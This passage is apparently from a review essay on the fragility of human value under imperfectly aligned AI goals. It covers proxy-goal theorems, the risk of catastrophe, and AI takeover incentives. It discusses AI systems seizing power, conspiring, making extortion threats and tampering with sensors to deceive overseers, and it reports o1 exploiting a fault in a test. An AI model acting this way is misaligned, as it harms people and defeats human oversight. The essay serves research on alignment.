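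The reasoning extends the proof of Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that, among the feasible states worth at least u, one scores highest on the AI's goal. If an attribute the goal omits can still be reduced in that state, the AI can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase something the goal includes. The resulting state scores higher than any feasible state worth at least u, so the highest-scoring feasible states are all worth less than u.

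Flo, a contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, summarizes a set of sufficient conditions: the returns from each good diminish towards zero, each unit costs at least some fixed amount, and neither the cost nor the value of one good depends on the level of the others. The referee who complained about the cost assumption called this independence "an incredibly strong assumption". It excludes goods that are worth having only together.

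### Neth's two objections

Neth doubts that Theorem 2, which seems to prove that value is fragile, explains why proxies fail. His first objection is that the theorem guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and they may not be. In his two-good example with floors at zero, an AI with an incomplete goal reduces the total from 6 to 4.25 for someone who starts with 3 of each good. The same AI makes someone who starts with 2 of each slightly better off, because that person's total was only 4. The floor on beauty limits the damage the AI can do.

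Neth also objects that compactness rules out any value function with a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than some amount, the set in the theorem is the set of all affordable states. This set is not compact, because the condition ignores the floors and a state stays affordable however far its attributes fall. Yet a limit on how bad things can get surely doesn't make an incomplete goal harmless. As an example, he replaces x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that always lies between 0 and 1. The AI still heads for the same corner and people would still prefer the balanced state, but Theorem 2 no longer applies.

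This objection matters especially for the paperclip claim. On the value scale, where extinction is 0, a future that loses everything is worth 0, but Theorem 2 is about futures that can be worse than extinction by any amount. Someone can believe that leaving out novelty would reduce the future's value to nothing without believing that badness has no limit. The theorem therefore makes a stronger assumption than the strong claim needs and reaches a stronger conclusion.

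### Balance instead of compactness

Neth proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one omitted good is above its floor in every best possible state. If it holds, the AI cannot end in a best state, because by Theorem 1 it pushes all the omitted goods to their floors. Neth defends the condition by picturing the goods as parties bargaining over resources. A fair settlement would give something to at least one of the parties the proxy fails to represent.

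When Minimal Balance fails, leaving something people value out of the AI's goal may do no harm. Suppose x + y can be at most 5, value is x + 2y, and the AI's goal includes only y. A unit of resources adds twice as much value when used for y as when used for x, so the best world has no x, and the AI produces that world.

Even when Minimal Balance holds, the AI may leave people better off than they were, as it does for the person who starts with 2 of each good. Neth's stronger condition, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted good is now above its floor and every possible state with that good at its floor is worse than the present one. When this condition holds, the AI must eventually make things worse than they were. In the two-good example, it holds for anyone who starts with equal amounts of happiness and beauty, if they have more than about 2.12 of each.

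He illustrates the idea with a university department that maximises its number of publications. Giving up a little significance per paper for many more papers might be a good trade. But if the present papers have some significance, and no number of worthless ones could make up for losing it, the department will end up worse off than it began. It seems reasonable to guess that the present world is in a similar position. People already devote effort to many of the things an AI's goal might omit, so the world has some of them now, and more of everything else might not make up for losing them. The guess is weaker for a world in extreme poverty, which an AI that raised only incomes and health might improve a great deal even if it ignored everything else.

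Both conditions concern where the AI ends up, and much of the harm can come very late. Suppose the AI starts with 3 units of each good. When it has raised happiness to 4 and cut beauty to 2, the total is back to 6, and happiness is at 94 per cent of the most the AI could achieve. Gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness removes the remaining two units of beauty and lowers the total to 4.25. An AI that stopped short of the maximum would have done little harm, and people could have revised its goal at that point if they had noticed the decline. Neth points to experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues, who trained AI systems on a simplified reward and saw true performance rise and then fall in a similar way.

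Neth also defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss, which this report calls regret, is the value of the best possible state minus the value of the state the AI produces. Actual proxy loss is the value of the starting state minus the value of the state the AI produces. In the two-good example, the ideal loss is about 2.4. The actual loss is 1.75 for the person who starts with 3 of each good and −0.25, a gain, for the person who starts with 2. If including beauty in the goal uses up less than 2.4 units of value, it is worth doing even for the person who would gain from the incomplete goal.

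We can't work out the size of these losses from the balance conditions. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on which states are better than others. The conditions are easy to accept because nobody has to agree on exact quantities of value, but for the same reason they hold equally for a trivial loss and a ruinous one. With the simple sum, leaving out beauty lowers the best total by 36 per cent. With Neth's S-shaped function, the same change lowers value from about 0.999 to 0.986.

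### Goods that add and goods that multiply

The size of the loss depends largely on how the goods combine. In the website example, value is a sum, so losing one good does not reduce the value of the others. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, value is a product. The best state is still 5 of each good, now worth 5⁴, or 625. An AI that ignores diversity and well-being acts as before, but the consequences are very different.

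| Floor for the two omitted goods | Share of the best value left if goods add | Share left if goods multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 1 | 80% | 8% |
| 0 | 71% | 0 |

The same contrast appears when the AI's goal includes nine of ten equally important goods, under the same budget, and the omitted one can fall to zero. If the goods add up, the best possible total is about 31.6 and the AI reaches 30, a loss of 5 per cent. If they multiply, the result is zero. The phone number analogy describes the second case, so anyone who finds it convincing has in effect already assumed that values multiply.

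Human values probably include some that act like factors in a product and some that act like terms in a sum. Subjective experience looks like a factor, because without it nobody enjoys any of the other goods. Novelty may be one as well, if endless repetition makes whatever the AI repeats worthless. A particular style of music looks more like one of many terms in a sum, and a future without it could still be close to the best. Freedom from pain may also be a term, but its value can fall far below zero, so leaving it out could produce a world worse than an empty one even if every other good were present in abundance.

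This supports Yudkowsky's careful claim better than the sweeping one. If values add together, a goal could omit many of them and still preserve most of the future's value, but if they multiply, omitting one could destroy all of it. Designers who don't know what they left out can't tell which kind of omission they made, and counting the values they included won't help. Even a complete list isn't enough, because an AI whose goal includes every good can still give up one entirely to get more of another. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), for example, a restaurant agent may sacrifice all customer satisfaction to serve more meals.

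## Goals that include everything but weigh it wrongly

The restaurant agent counts both meals and customer satisfaction but gives them the wrong relative weights, so its goal is a trade-off proxy. Neth describes an innocent way this can happen. People value αx + βy, but nobody knows the weights α and β, so the designers settle for the plain sum x + y.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, by Winter Cross, Léo Cymbalista, Alfred Harwood and Jose Faustino, covers such proxies and two other kinds of near miss. In each case, researchers train an AI until its goal, g, passes a test of similarity to the human value function, f, and then let it optimise the world.

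### What counts as a catastrophe

Cross and colleagues define an optimiser as a rule that takes the AI's goal g, its power k and the initial probabilities p of the possible worlds, and returns new probabilities, Ω_k(g, p). At k = 0 the probabilities stay the same. As k rises, the expected score on g never falls, and as k goes to infinity nearly all the probability moves to worlds that score close to the maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the initial probability of each world x by e^{kg(x)} and rescales the results to sum to 1.

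A goal is η-catastrophic if, for every optimiser and every set of initial probabilities,

$$\limsup_{k\to\infty} \mathbb{E}_{\Omega_k(g,p)}[f(x)] \le \eta.$$

If a goal is η-catastrophic, an AI with unlimited power that optimises it leaves people with an expected value of at most η, however it optimises. Regret is then at least the best achievable value minus η. If η is the value of the worst possible world, the goal is catastrophic without qualification. For a high η, the word "catastrophic" is too strong. If the best world has a value of 1, a goal that always left people with exactly 0.9 would be 0.9-catastrophic. Because the lowest point on this scale is the worst possible world, not extinction, a fully catastrophic goal may lead to something worse than extinction.

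### One disagreement at a railway junction

Two trains approach a junction where an AI sets the two switches. People most want both trains to go straight. A turn delays a train, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting | Value to people | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

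The AI values three of the four settings exactly as people do, but it crashes the trains because it ranks the fourth, which it misjudges, above the others. A weak optimiser would cause the crash only some of the time. If the four settings start out equally likely, a Boltzmann optimiser causes it with probability 25 per cent at k = 0, 70 per cent at k = 10 and 99 per cent at k = 50.

A junction with more switches has the same problem. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, so an AI could have an agreement rate above 99.9999 per cent and still choose a crash. Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where people value every state below 1, and some states more than others, a catastrophic goal can pass the test if the test allows disagreement about even one state.

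Perfect states, those that people value at 1, give some protection against catastrophic goals. If there are m perfect states, and people use at least three different values overall, a catastrophic goal needs m + 1 disagreements, because the AI must mark down every perfect state and mark up the worst one. Part of this protection comes from the strict definition of "catastrophic". If people valued the straight setting at 1, and the AI scored both that setting and the crash at 1, the AI would have no preference between them. Some optimisers would send the trains straight, so the goal would not count as catastrophic, even though others could cause the crash.

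### A spike too thin to find

The second model replaces the list of states with a continuous world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a bounded space. Exact agreement is too strict a requirement here, so the test instead requires that, for a sampled world, the probability that the AI's score differs from the human value by more than a tolerance α is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic goal can pass this test for every human value function and every positive α and β, however small.

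They construct such a goal by altering the human value function. First they trim its highest and lowest values by less than α, which the test permits. Then they take a world that people rate as the worst possible and raise its score to 1 with a thin spike, which also makes the scores of very similar worlds too high. A second spike lowers the score of another world to 0, so that the AI's scores still cover the full range from 0 to 1. Both spikes are thin enough that a sampled world lands in one with probability below β. Only the tip of the upward spike now scores 1, so a sufficiently powerful optimiser ends up in the world that people rate as the worst possible.

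Making the spike thinner delays this less than one might expect. Imagine a million ordinary worlds that the AI scores at 0.9 and one terrible world that it scores at 1, all equally likely at first. A Boltzmann optimiser has an even chance of choosing the terrible world when its power is about 138. With a billion ordinary worlds, the power needed is about 207, so making the error a thousand times rarer raises the power needed by only half. Limits on power can still help. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a goal specified in few bits can improve on the present if the AI's capabilities are limited enough.

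Requiring the AI's score to lie within ε of the human value in every world would exclude such spikes. The AI scores its favourite world at least as high as the best world for humans. It can overrate its favourite by at most ε and underrate the best by at most ε, so regret is at most 2ε. If the best world has a value of 1, a maximum error of 0.05 would guarantee people at least 0.9. Cross (2026), in *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, accepts that a condition of this kind filters out the worst goals, but doubts that anyone could guarantee it, because changing the goal in one tiny region is enough to violate it.

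### Wrong rates of exchange

The score of a trade-off proxy must rise with each good that people value, so a world that is worse in every respect always scores lower. The AI therefore never passes up more of one good when the others would stay the same. It ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states in which no good can increase unless another falls.

People may like some parts of that frontier much less than others. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the feasible region is bounded, an η-catastrophic trade-off proxy exists if and only if some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people. For any frontier point, they can construct a score that rises with every good and is highest only at that point. A complete list of goods therefore guarantees people no more than the value of the worst frontier point. That point is usually better for people than the worst feasible state,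 because the AI could usually have produced less of everything.

How much people lose depends heavily on which combinations of goods are possible. Let people value amounts a and b of two goods at 2a + b, while the AI maximises a + 2b, and neither amount can be negative. Suppose first that a + b can be at most 1. People would choose a = 1, which is worth 2 to them. The AI chooses b = 1, which is worth 1 to them, so they lose half of the achievable value.

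Now suppose that a² + b² can be at most 1. People would choose a = 2/√5 and b = 1/√5, which is worth √5, or about 2.24, to them. The AI would choose a = 1/√5 and b = 2/√5, which is worth 4/√5, or about 1.79, to people. The AI's goal is just as wrong as before, but people lose only a fifth of the value they could have had.

The straight limit gives an all-or-nothing result, as the linear goals did earlier. With the round limit, each further unit of a good requires giving up more of the others, as in the website example, so the AI chooses a mixture. The table gives the share of the best achievable value that people keep in these two cases and a few others.

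| People value | AI maximises | Kept if a + b ≤ 1 | Kept if a² + b² ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 2a + 1.1b | 100% | 99.9% |
| 2a + b | a + b | 50% to 100% | 95% |
| 2a + b | a + 2b | 50% | 80% |
| a × b | a + 2b | 0 | 80% |

The second row has a range because the AI is indifferent between all ways of using up the budget. In the last row, value is a product, but the AI treats it as a sum. With the straight limit, the AI drops *a* entirely and people lose everything, just as they would if the goal had left *a* out.

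People can lose more than half of the best value when value is a sum. If b takes more resources to produce, so that a + 1.9b can be at most 1, the AI that maximises a + 2b still puts everything into b. It gets about 0.53 units, and people keep 26 per cent of the best value. That is close to the minimum for this pair of goals, which is a quarter, because the AI gives a half the human weight and b double, making the relative weight wrong by a factor of 4. In general, if value is a weighted sum of goods that cannot be negative, and no relative weight is wrong by more than a factor of r, people keep at least 1/r of the best value whatever the feasible region looks like. To guarantee them nine tenths, the relative weights need to be right to within about 11 per cent.

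This tolerance is fairly generous, and real limits are often rounder than the worst case. For example, a society that wants more art and less science soon runs out of people who would make better artists than scientists. The limit looks straighter when dividing galaxies between two uses, because the thousandth galaxy converts about as easily as the first. So wrong weights might do little damage for a long time, then much more once an AI is dividing up very large resources.

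### Steps that score as ends

A goal can also give weight to something people want only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. If she chose them only for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but it will serve her more vegetables if it concludes that she likes them.

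They show how badly this can go in a model with three states. The AI earns nothing in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and a large reward, M, at the terminal goal. It can reach the terminal goal only through the instrumental one, where it can also stay indefinitely. After reaching the terminal goal, it returns to the common state, and each attempt to leave that state succeeds with a small probability ε.

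With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, a full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. If the AI's learned reward function scores the instrumental goal at 5 instead of −1, a full round appears to earn 1.03 per step and staying at the instrumental goal appears to earn 5, so the AI stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest average the model allows. Any score above 0.99 would have the same effect, so an error of 2 points on a scale that reaches 100 is enough to produce the worst behaviour instead of the best.

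People lose 1.97 per step, which is less than twice the error and so consistent with the earlier bound on regret. The error is small compared with the top reward of 100 but large compared with 0.97, the most anyone could earn on average. Designers who base a tolerance on the largest rewards could therefore set it far too loosely.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for their three-state model. They treat the learned reward as a blend of a state's true reward and its long-run value, which includes whatever the state leads to. For any fixed degree of blending, however slight, the AI gets stuck at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε small enough. They expect a similar failure wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some poorly rewarded state on the way to them is easy to revisit, but they have not proved this for more complex settings.

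Their paper also explains why training might produce this error. In a common method of reward learning, people compare short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes that they judge only what happens in each clip. But people also care about where the behaviour is leading. If they compare single steps and judge them by long-run value, the algorithm learns that value instead of the reward. Something like this happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

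### Whether training would produce such goals

The theorem about spikes is much weaker evidence about training. Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic goals can pass a test, but they say they have not shown that such goals are likely. They call their spiked function "not particularly natural" and expect most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

Cross points out that assuming training favours simple goals is not enough to estimate the likelihood of catastrophe. A spike at exactly the wrong place takes extra information to describe, but a goal's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it (formally, on a choice of universal Turing machine), and some languages make catastrophe almost certain while others make it almost impossible. An estimate would need a language that matches what real training favours, but no such language is known.

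The training objective matters too. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two objectives for cases in which a proxy diverges from the intended goal after training. An AI trained to maximise average value can be nearly optimal and still pursue the proxy, because an average can hide a rare disaster, as the agreement rate does at the railway junction. Minimising the largest expected regret rules out such an AI if training gets close enough to the optimum, because the worst case counts in full however rare it is.

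Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives reasons to expect the errors in an AI's values to be small and harmless. She notes that people's values would probably still differ after long reflection, and that one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that range, its rule would be no worse in expectation than rule by some other human. She allows that this could still be a huge loss to someone whose own values would have produced a far better future. Imperfect alignment therefore does not imply doom, but nobody knows how close to human values an AI's values must be to avoid it.

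Grace also doubts that training leaves out whole values. She compares omitting boredom from a list of human values to a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face from memory. Systems that learn from many examples make different mistakes, and the faces they generate almost always have noses. She thinks an AI that learned her values as well as AI has learned faces might carry them out better than she does. She asks what goal could be that close to human values and still be disastrous, and wonders whether an example would be valuing satisfaction "a smidgen more relative to joy" than is right.

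The arithmetic supports her claim in that example. If an AI maximises 2a + 1.1b when people value 2a + b, they lose at most about 9 per cent of the best possible value, and usually far less.

Her critics reply that generating a typical face is the wrong comparison, because an image generator produces samples that resemble its training data, while an AI that pursues a goal looks for whatever scores highest. When researchers searched for images that maximised a recogniser's score, they got strange patterns that no person would take for a face. Defenders of the analogy answer that modern image generators do not maximise such a score, and that future AI systems need not either. An AI that imitates good plans might work acceptably with a model of human values that would fail under a thorough search for the highest score. But people will want plans better than any human has made, and there are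 no examples of those to imitate.

The critics also answer her question about what a disastrous near miss would look like. Suppose an AI tampers with the cameras and sensors that people rely on, so that everything appears to be going well. People who rate outcomes by what they see will give this one the highest rating. A goal learned from their ratings could be accurate in every ordinary situation and badly wrong in this one. This error resembles the spike in the theorem, but it arises from the ratings themselves, so more data of the same kind would not remove it. People can correct a generator that forgets the nose because they recognise faces almost perfectly, but they are much worse at recognising a good world, especially when something is working to make a bad one look good.

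## Whether an AI that cares a little would leave people a good share

An AI with a badly wrong idea of a good world might still care slightly about people. Some researchers think that would be enough for it to give everyone alive a good life, because doing so would take only a tiny fraction of the resources in the billions of galaxies within its reach. Their argument also assumes that an AI would probably have at least a faint wish for people to do well.

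### The price of keeping people alive

The first two premises are mostly physics. Yudkowsky gives figures for them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), although he rejects the conclusion. The earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the earth.

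An AI that spared humanity would lose more from delay than from giving up sunlight. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, estimated the loss in a reply to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). An AI that built up its industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill many people as a by-product. Keeping the earth habitable would slow it down by about a month, he guessed. Distant galaxies drift out of reach as the universe expands, so any delay loses some of them for good, but the process takes billions of years. If an AI's reachable resources shrank evenly to nothing over ten billion years, it would lose about one part in 120 billion from a month's delay. Christiano himself guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources.

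Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) gives similar figures. Preserving the whole earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less, and running digital copies of their brains might take a trillionth. People may not choose the option that uses the fewest resources.

An AI would not spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. Soares argues that a wholly indifferent AI would kill everyone, because it could burn the biosphere for energy, enclose the sun, and remove the risk that people build a rival superintelligence. Yudkowsky compares the earth's sunlight to $77 out of Bernard Arnault's fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but his wealth gives him no reason to send it to a stranger. So the argument depends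 on the third premise, that the AI would want people to live.

Christiano finds that premise plausible. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on helping aliens, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be a similar jumble, and he can't think of a convincing model of AI psychology that would justify confidence that it wouldn't care about people at all. He thinks the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people is closer to 50 per cent than to 99.

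Redwood Research estimates that an AI that takes over has perhaps an 85 per cent chance of having some small motive to keep people alive. It puts the chance that a small motive is not enough at 20 per cent, because the AI might be in a hurry, be racing other AIs, or never get round to so minor a priority. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that the motive keeps people alive. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to harm people, Redwood expects about half of all people to die, and puts the chance of extinction at 25 per cent. Christiano also thinks war between AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. A few days' delay would matter little to a society of AIs as a whole, but it could make one of them lose the war. Redwood's and Christiano's numbers are both rough personal judgements.

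Even if everyone survived, the AI would hold all but a sliver of the universe, and the outcome share would be almost 1. The argument that an AI would spare people because doing so takes few resources does not extend to giving them nine tenths of the world, which would take far more. Soares says that whether humanity ends up with a spare asteroid or nothing matters little to him compared with losing everything else. One reader replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed.

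### What a slight preference has to mean

A billionth of the reachable universe is a small fraction, but it could still be a whole galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and critics of the hopeful argument think its absolute size matters. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI with a linear goal gives everything to the option that scores higher.

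Suppose that an AI controls a billion galaxies, that keeping people alive costs it one of them, and that it values their survival at w. If its other goals are linear, it will pay only if w is more than it could get from a whole galaxy. If they are logarithmic, giving up the galaxy costs it

$$\ln(10^9) - \ln(10^9 - 1) \approx 10^{-9},$$

so any w above a billionth is enough. The same is true of an AI with a thousand times as many galaxies, provided that the cost is still one part in a billion.

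"Caring slightly" can mean being willing to give up a small share of what one has, or it can mean preferring that people survive when little else is at stake. The argument that a slightly caring AI would leave people a good share requires the first meaning. Its defenders reply that this willingness is normal in humans, since even people with broadly utilitarian views would not kill everyone on earth to gain one more galaxy. That seems true, but those people probably hold back because they think killing is wrong, not because they have compared the outcomes. An AI that cared only about outcomes would not have that restraint, and nobody has shown which kind of motive training would produce.

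### Many ways for people to get what they want

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would pick up such a preference. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect a bad result even if an AI does spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want".

An AI that cares a little about people might still not leave them a good share, partly because its other preferences would distort its wish to preserve them. People who want to preserve nature might, if they could, stop insect larvae from eating other animals alive, or at least numb the pain. They also dislike suffering, so what they preserved would not be nature as it is. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too.

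The other reason is that "people getting what they want" can mean many things. Yudkowsky and Soares give four examples, as illustrations rather than predictions. The AI might grant every wish within a small energy budget, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, even if they came to resent those values. It might count almost every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, because they are the most numerous. Or it might turn people into digital minds and leave them alone in a computer drifting through space, where the first to master the system would rule the others until the stars died.

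In the comments on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano answered a similar argument by saying that when people try to help someone and find that the person hates the help, they usually try something else. Consulting people would deal with some of the cases above, since those who were stuck with the values of the 2020s, or who had lost out to nematodes, could complain. It would help less with the wishes, because there people ask for the thing that ruins them, and it would not help the digital minds if the AI had stopped listening. Another commenter pointed out that a helper who is afraid of doing harm can leave the others alone.

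An AI might also lose its kindness as it reflects on its values. One participant in that discussion expected that, after long thought, he would give beings no special consideration just because they already exist, since better ones were possible. Another replied that an AI with any kindness would steer its reflection away from results it could see were horrifying. A third loathed factory farming and would spend a large part of his resources to end it, but would not mind a future without chickens. An AI that felt the same way about people might let all existing people live out pleasant lives but see no need for another generation.

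### Near misses that are worse than extinction

If training can leave an AI with a trace of kindness, it might also leave a trace of cruelty, or of pleasure in having power over others. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* raised this with Christiano, who agreed that an AI could well care about people in ways that conflict with their wishes and denied only that it would be completely indifferent. But indifference leads at worst to extinction, which is 0 on the value scale, and a world that keeps people alive in misery could be worth less than 0. A future worth −1 is so bad that a fair coin toss between it and the best feasible future is no better than extinction.

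Reducing Suffering, a website of essays, calls such cases near misses and warns that an AI whose alignment was slightly wrong could cause astronomical suffering. In some of these cases, people who promoted their values more successfully would make the future worse by those same values.

*Pessimistic Shard Theory* argues that most of the things an AI could do to people are bad for them, so an AI that keeps people around for some reason other than their welfare will probably treat them badly. Its example is an AI that prevents deaths, makes diamonds and seeks power. The AI works out that people without limbs get into fewer fights and jump off fewer bridges, and that removing everyone's limbs would also let it make more diamonds, so it removes them.

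This argument assumes that the AI wants people to exist enough to spend resources on it, but gives their happiness little or no weight. It also assumes that people can't escape, even by dying. Some readers objected that such an advanced AI could easily end hunger and disease, so life might still be worth living on balance. The author replied that the AI would never base a decision on whether people were happy with the result. But an AI that ignores happiness has no particular reason to cause misery. Keeping a body alive might take the fewest resources if it were unconscious, which would leave the world near 0. An AI would produce lasting suffering only if it had some use for people who were awake and suffering, or wanted something that brought suffering with it.

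A fully aligned AI would keep people alive, and most misaligned ones might not, so survival would be some evidence that the AI's values were right. That evidence is weaker if misaligned AIs are more likely to spare people. Suppose that a fifth of the AIs that might end up in charge are fully aligned. If only 5 per cent of the others would leave anyone alive, survivors should be about 83 per cent confident that their AI is aligned. If 75 per cent of the others would, as Redwood's estimate implies, survivors should be only 25 per cent confident.

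### Whether an AI with a tenth would stop there

If an AI holds only a tenth of the world and its goal is satiable, that tenth may be enough to satisfy it. Some preferences take few resources to satisfy. Redwood Research compares them to hunger, which is hardly an aligned motive but is compatible with being a good person. On this view, such preferences become dangerous when an AI can best satisfy them by evading its developers' control, so developers should satisfy them first.

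Yudkowsky doubts that developers would settle for an AI so easily satisfied. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training an AI on increasingly hard problems makes it more tenacious. In one security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found a second fault, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had the copy print the answer. The episode is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but weaker evidence against goals that can be fully satisfied, because an AI can be very persistent about a limited task like this one without wanting anything more afterwards.

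Even an AI with a limited goal might seek more resources, as when an AI that has made its ten paperclips keeps checking them. A deadline helps because an AI whose only goal is to deliver milk within the next ten minutes has either succeeded or failed when the time is up, and no later check can change that. Asking for the milk "as soon as possible" does not help in the same way, because an AI that doubted its first delivery could keep checking and deliver again.

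A goal that recurs may also discourage an AI from endlessly checking its work. An AI that wanted exactly ten million paperclips every year could seize the earth to recount this year's, but people might fight back and disrupt next year's production. This restraint would last only while people could fight back. The AI would also care about production in every future year, so it would have a reason to protect its factories from anything that might ever interrupt them.

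People in charge of the other nine tenths could threaten the AI because, as Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?*, people who have built one superintelligence could build another. A commenter replied that the AI could guard against this with several superintelligent police for every human, which would take few resources compared with keeping the humans alive. The AI would not need to take the nine tenths to be safe, but it might insist on policing them. The outcome share would then stay at 0.1, but people would lose control of their own part of the world.

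### When taking the rest would pay

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses an AI's incentive to take over using five factors: how satisfied the AI would be without a takeover, how much it would value the world after a successful one, how strongly it objects to the steps involved, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad it would find failure.

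An AI with a linear goal that would lose only its tenth by failing should, as before, try once its chance of success, p, is above 10 per cent. If the whole world is worth 1 to it and failure is worth −1, it should try only when

$$p - (1 - p) > 0.1,$$

which means a chance above 55 per cent. An AI with a satiable goal that already gets 0.99 from its tenth needs a chance above 99 per cent, even if failure would cost it only what it has. None of these thresholds protects people from an AI that is certain to win. It would take over for the last hundredth unless it objected to doing so, and this could be true even of an AI with good values.

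The fragility of value matters more when a takeover would be difficult, because it could lead an AI to attempt one even at poor odds. People fear that a world optimised for an AI's values would be worthless to them. By the same reasoning, a world optimised for human values might be worthless to the AI, which would then have little to lose by attempting a takeover.

A secure tenth makes the AI's position less desperate and may remove the temptation to join a conspiracy. If ten equal AIs had to work together to win, a linear AI could expect only a tenth of the world from success, and it already has that. The AI might also not mind a world run by people if they had varied aims and pursued none to the extreme, or if its own goals were short-term and a takeover would disrupt them. People could improve its prospects further by making credible promises to share power. In *How human-like do safe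 AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with strange motives might refuse to seize power, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on this.

### Compromise or conquest

Some optimists think that people and AIs could get on well without sharing any values. A company could pay a paperclip maximiser a wage, which the AI could spend on paperclips. A more capable AI would earn more. An attempt at conquest might fail, and the AIs planning it would need allies, any of whom could give them away. Wars also destroy things that both sides want. On this view, people would live comfortably on their capital and on state benefits, as many retired people do now. AIs would have a reason to respect people's property, because each AI would one day be obsolete and would not want to have set a precedent for robbing the obsolete.

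Yudkowsky disputes one part of this case, the claim that trade must be worth more to a superintelligence than taking what people have. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. Each country wants 30 of both. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours. But the example only compares trade with no trade, and Freedonia might do better still by taking Sylvania's land. Horses lost their jobs when cars arrived because their work was no longer worth the price of their hay.

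So the case for compromise has to rest on law and the balance of power, not on the value of human labour. Fear of setting a precedent might help, but AIs could also agree on a rule that protected old AIs and left people out. Compromise looks most attractive while no group of AIs can be sure of winning a war. People would depend on compromise most once a group could win at little risk, but by then most of the reasons for it would have disappeared.

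### Gains from trade, and threats

If the shares were secure, the two sides could still improve on them by trading. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that groups with different values could gain enormously from trade. Suppose most people want a familiar, pleasant utopia and a minority want the greatest possible total of well-being. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also share the same resources. Some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, and a society of blissful and wise beings would satisfy both groups. Similarly, if people cared mostly about nearby stars and an AI was happy with distant ones, they might lose very little by giving it a tenth of the universe.

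The gains from trade are small when both sides value the same resources linearly, as with people and the paperclip maximiser. Similar values can make trade harder. Two people who both value worship but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. An AI that wanted a slightly wrong version of human flourishing might therefore be harder to bargain with than a paperclip maximiser content with lifeless planets.

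Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. Carrying out even a few such threats could do great damage. Suppose people hold nine tenths of the world's resources and the AI spends a tenth of its own share, or a hundredth of all resources, on things they abhor. If each unit spent this way does as much harm as 90 units spent well do good, the harm cancels all the good people could do with their share, since 0.9 − 0.01 × 90 = 0. Any greater harm would make the future, in the words of Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, "worse than nothing".

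Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. Those with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion. Forethought is not sure that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented this, or that such a system would last. If one were accepted and lasted, trade could lead to a mostly great future on most of the moral views discussed in the essay, though probably not on linear ones. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. It also recommends giving a small share of resources to views that are easily satisfied, which could bring about a nearly ideal future by their standards and would take very little from everyone else.

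## What a lost tenth costs on different theories of value

Suppose the division of resources holds and nobody carries out a threat. People have nine tenths of everything within reach and put it to the best possible use. The AI fills its tenth with paperclips, which have no feelings and do no harm. The loss compared with a world without paperclips depends on how value grows with resources.

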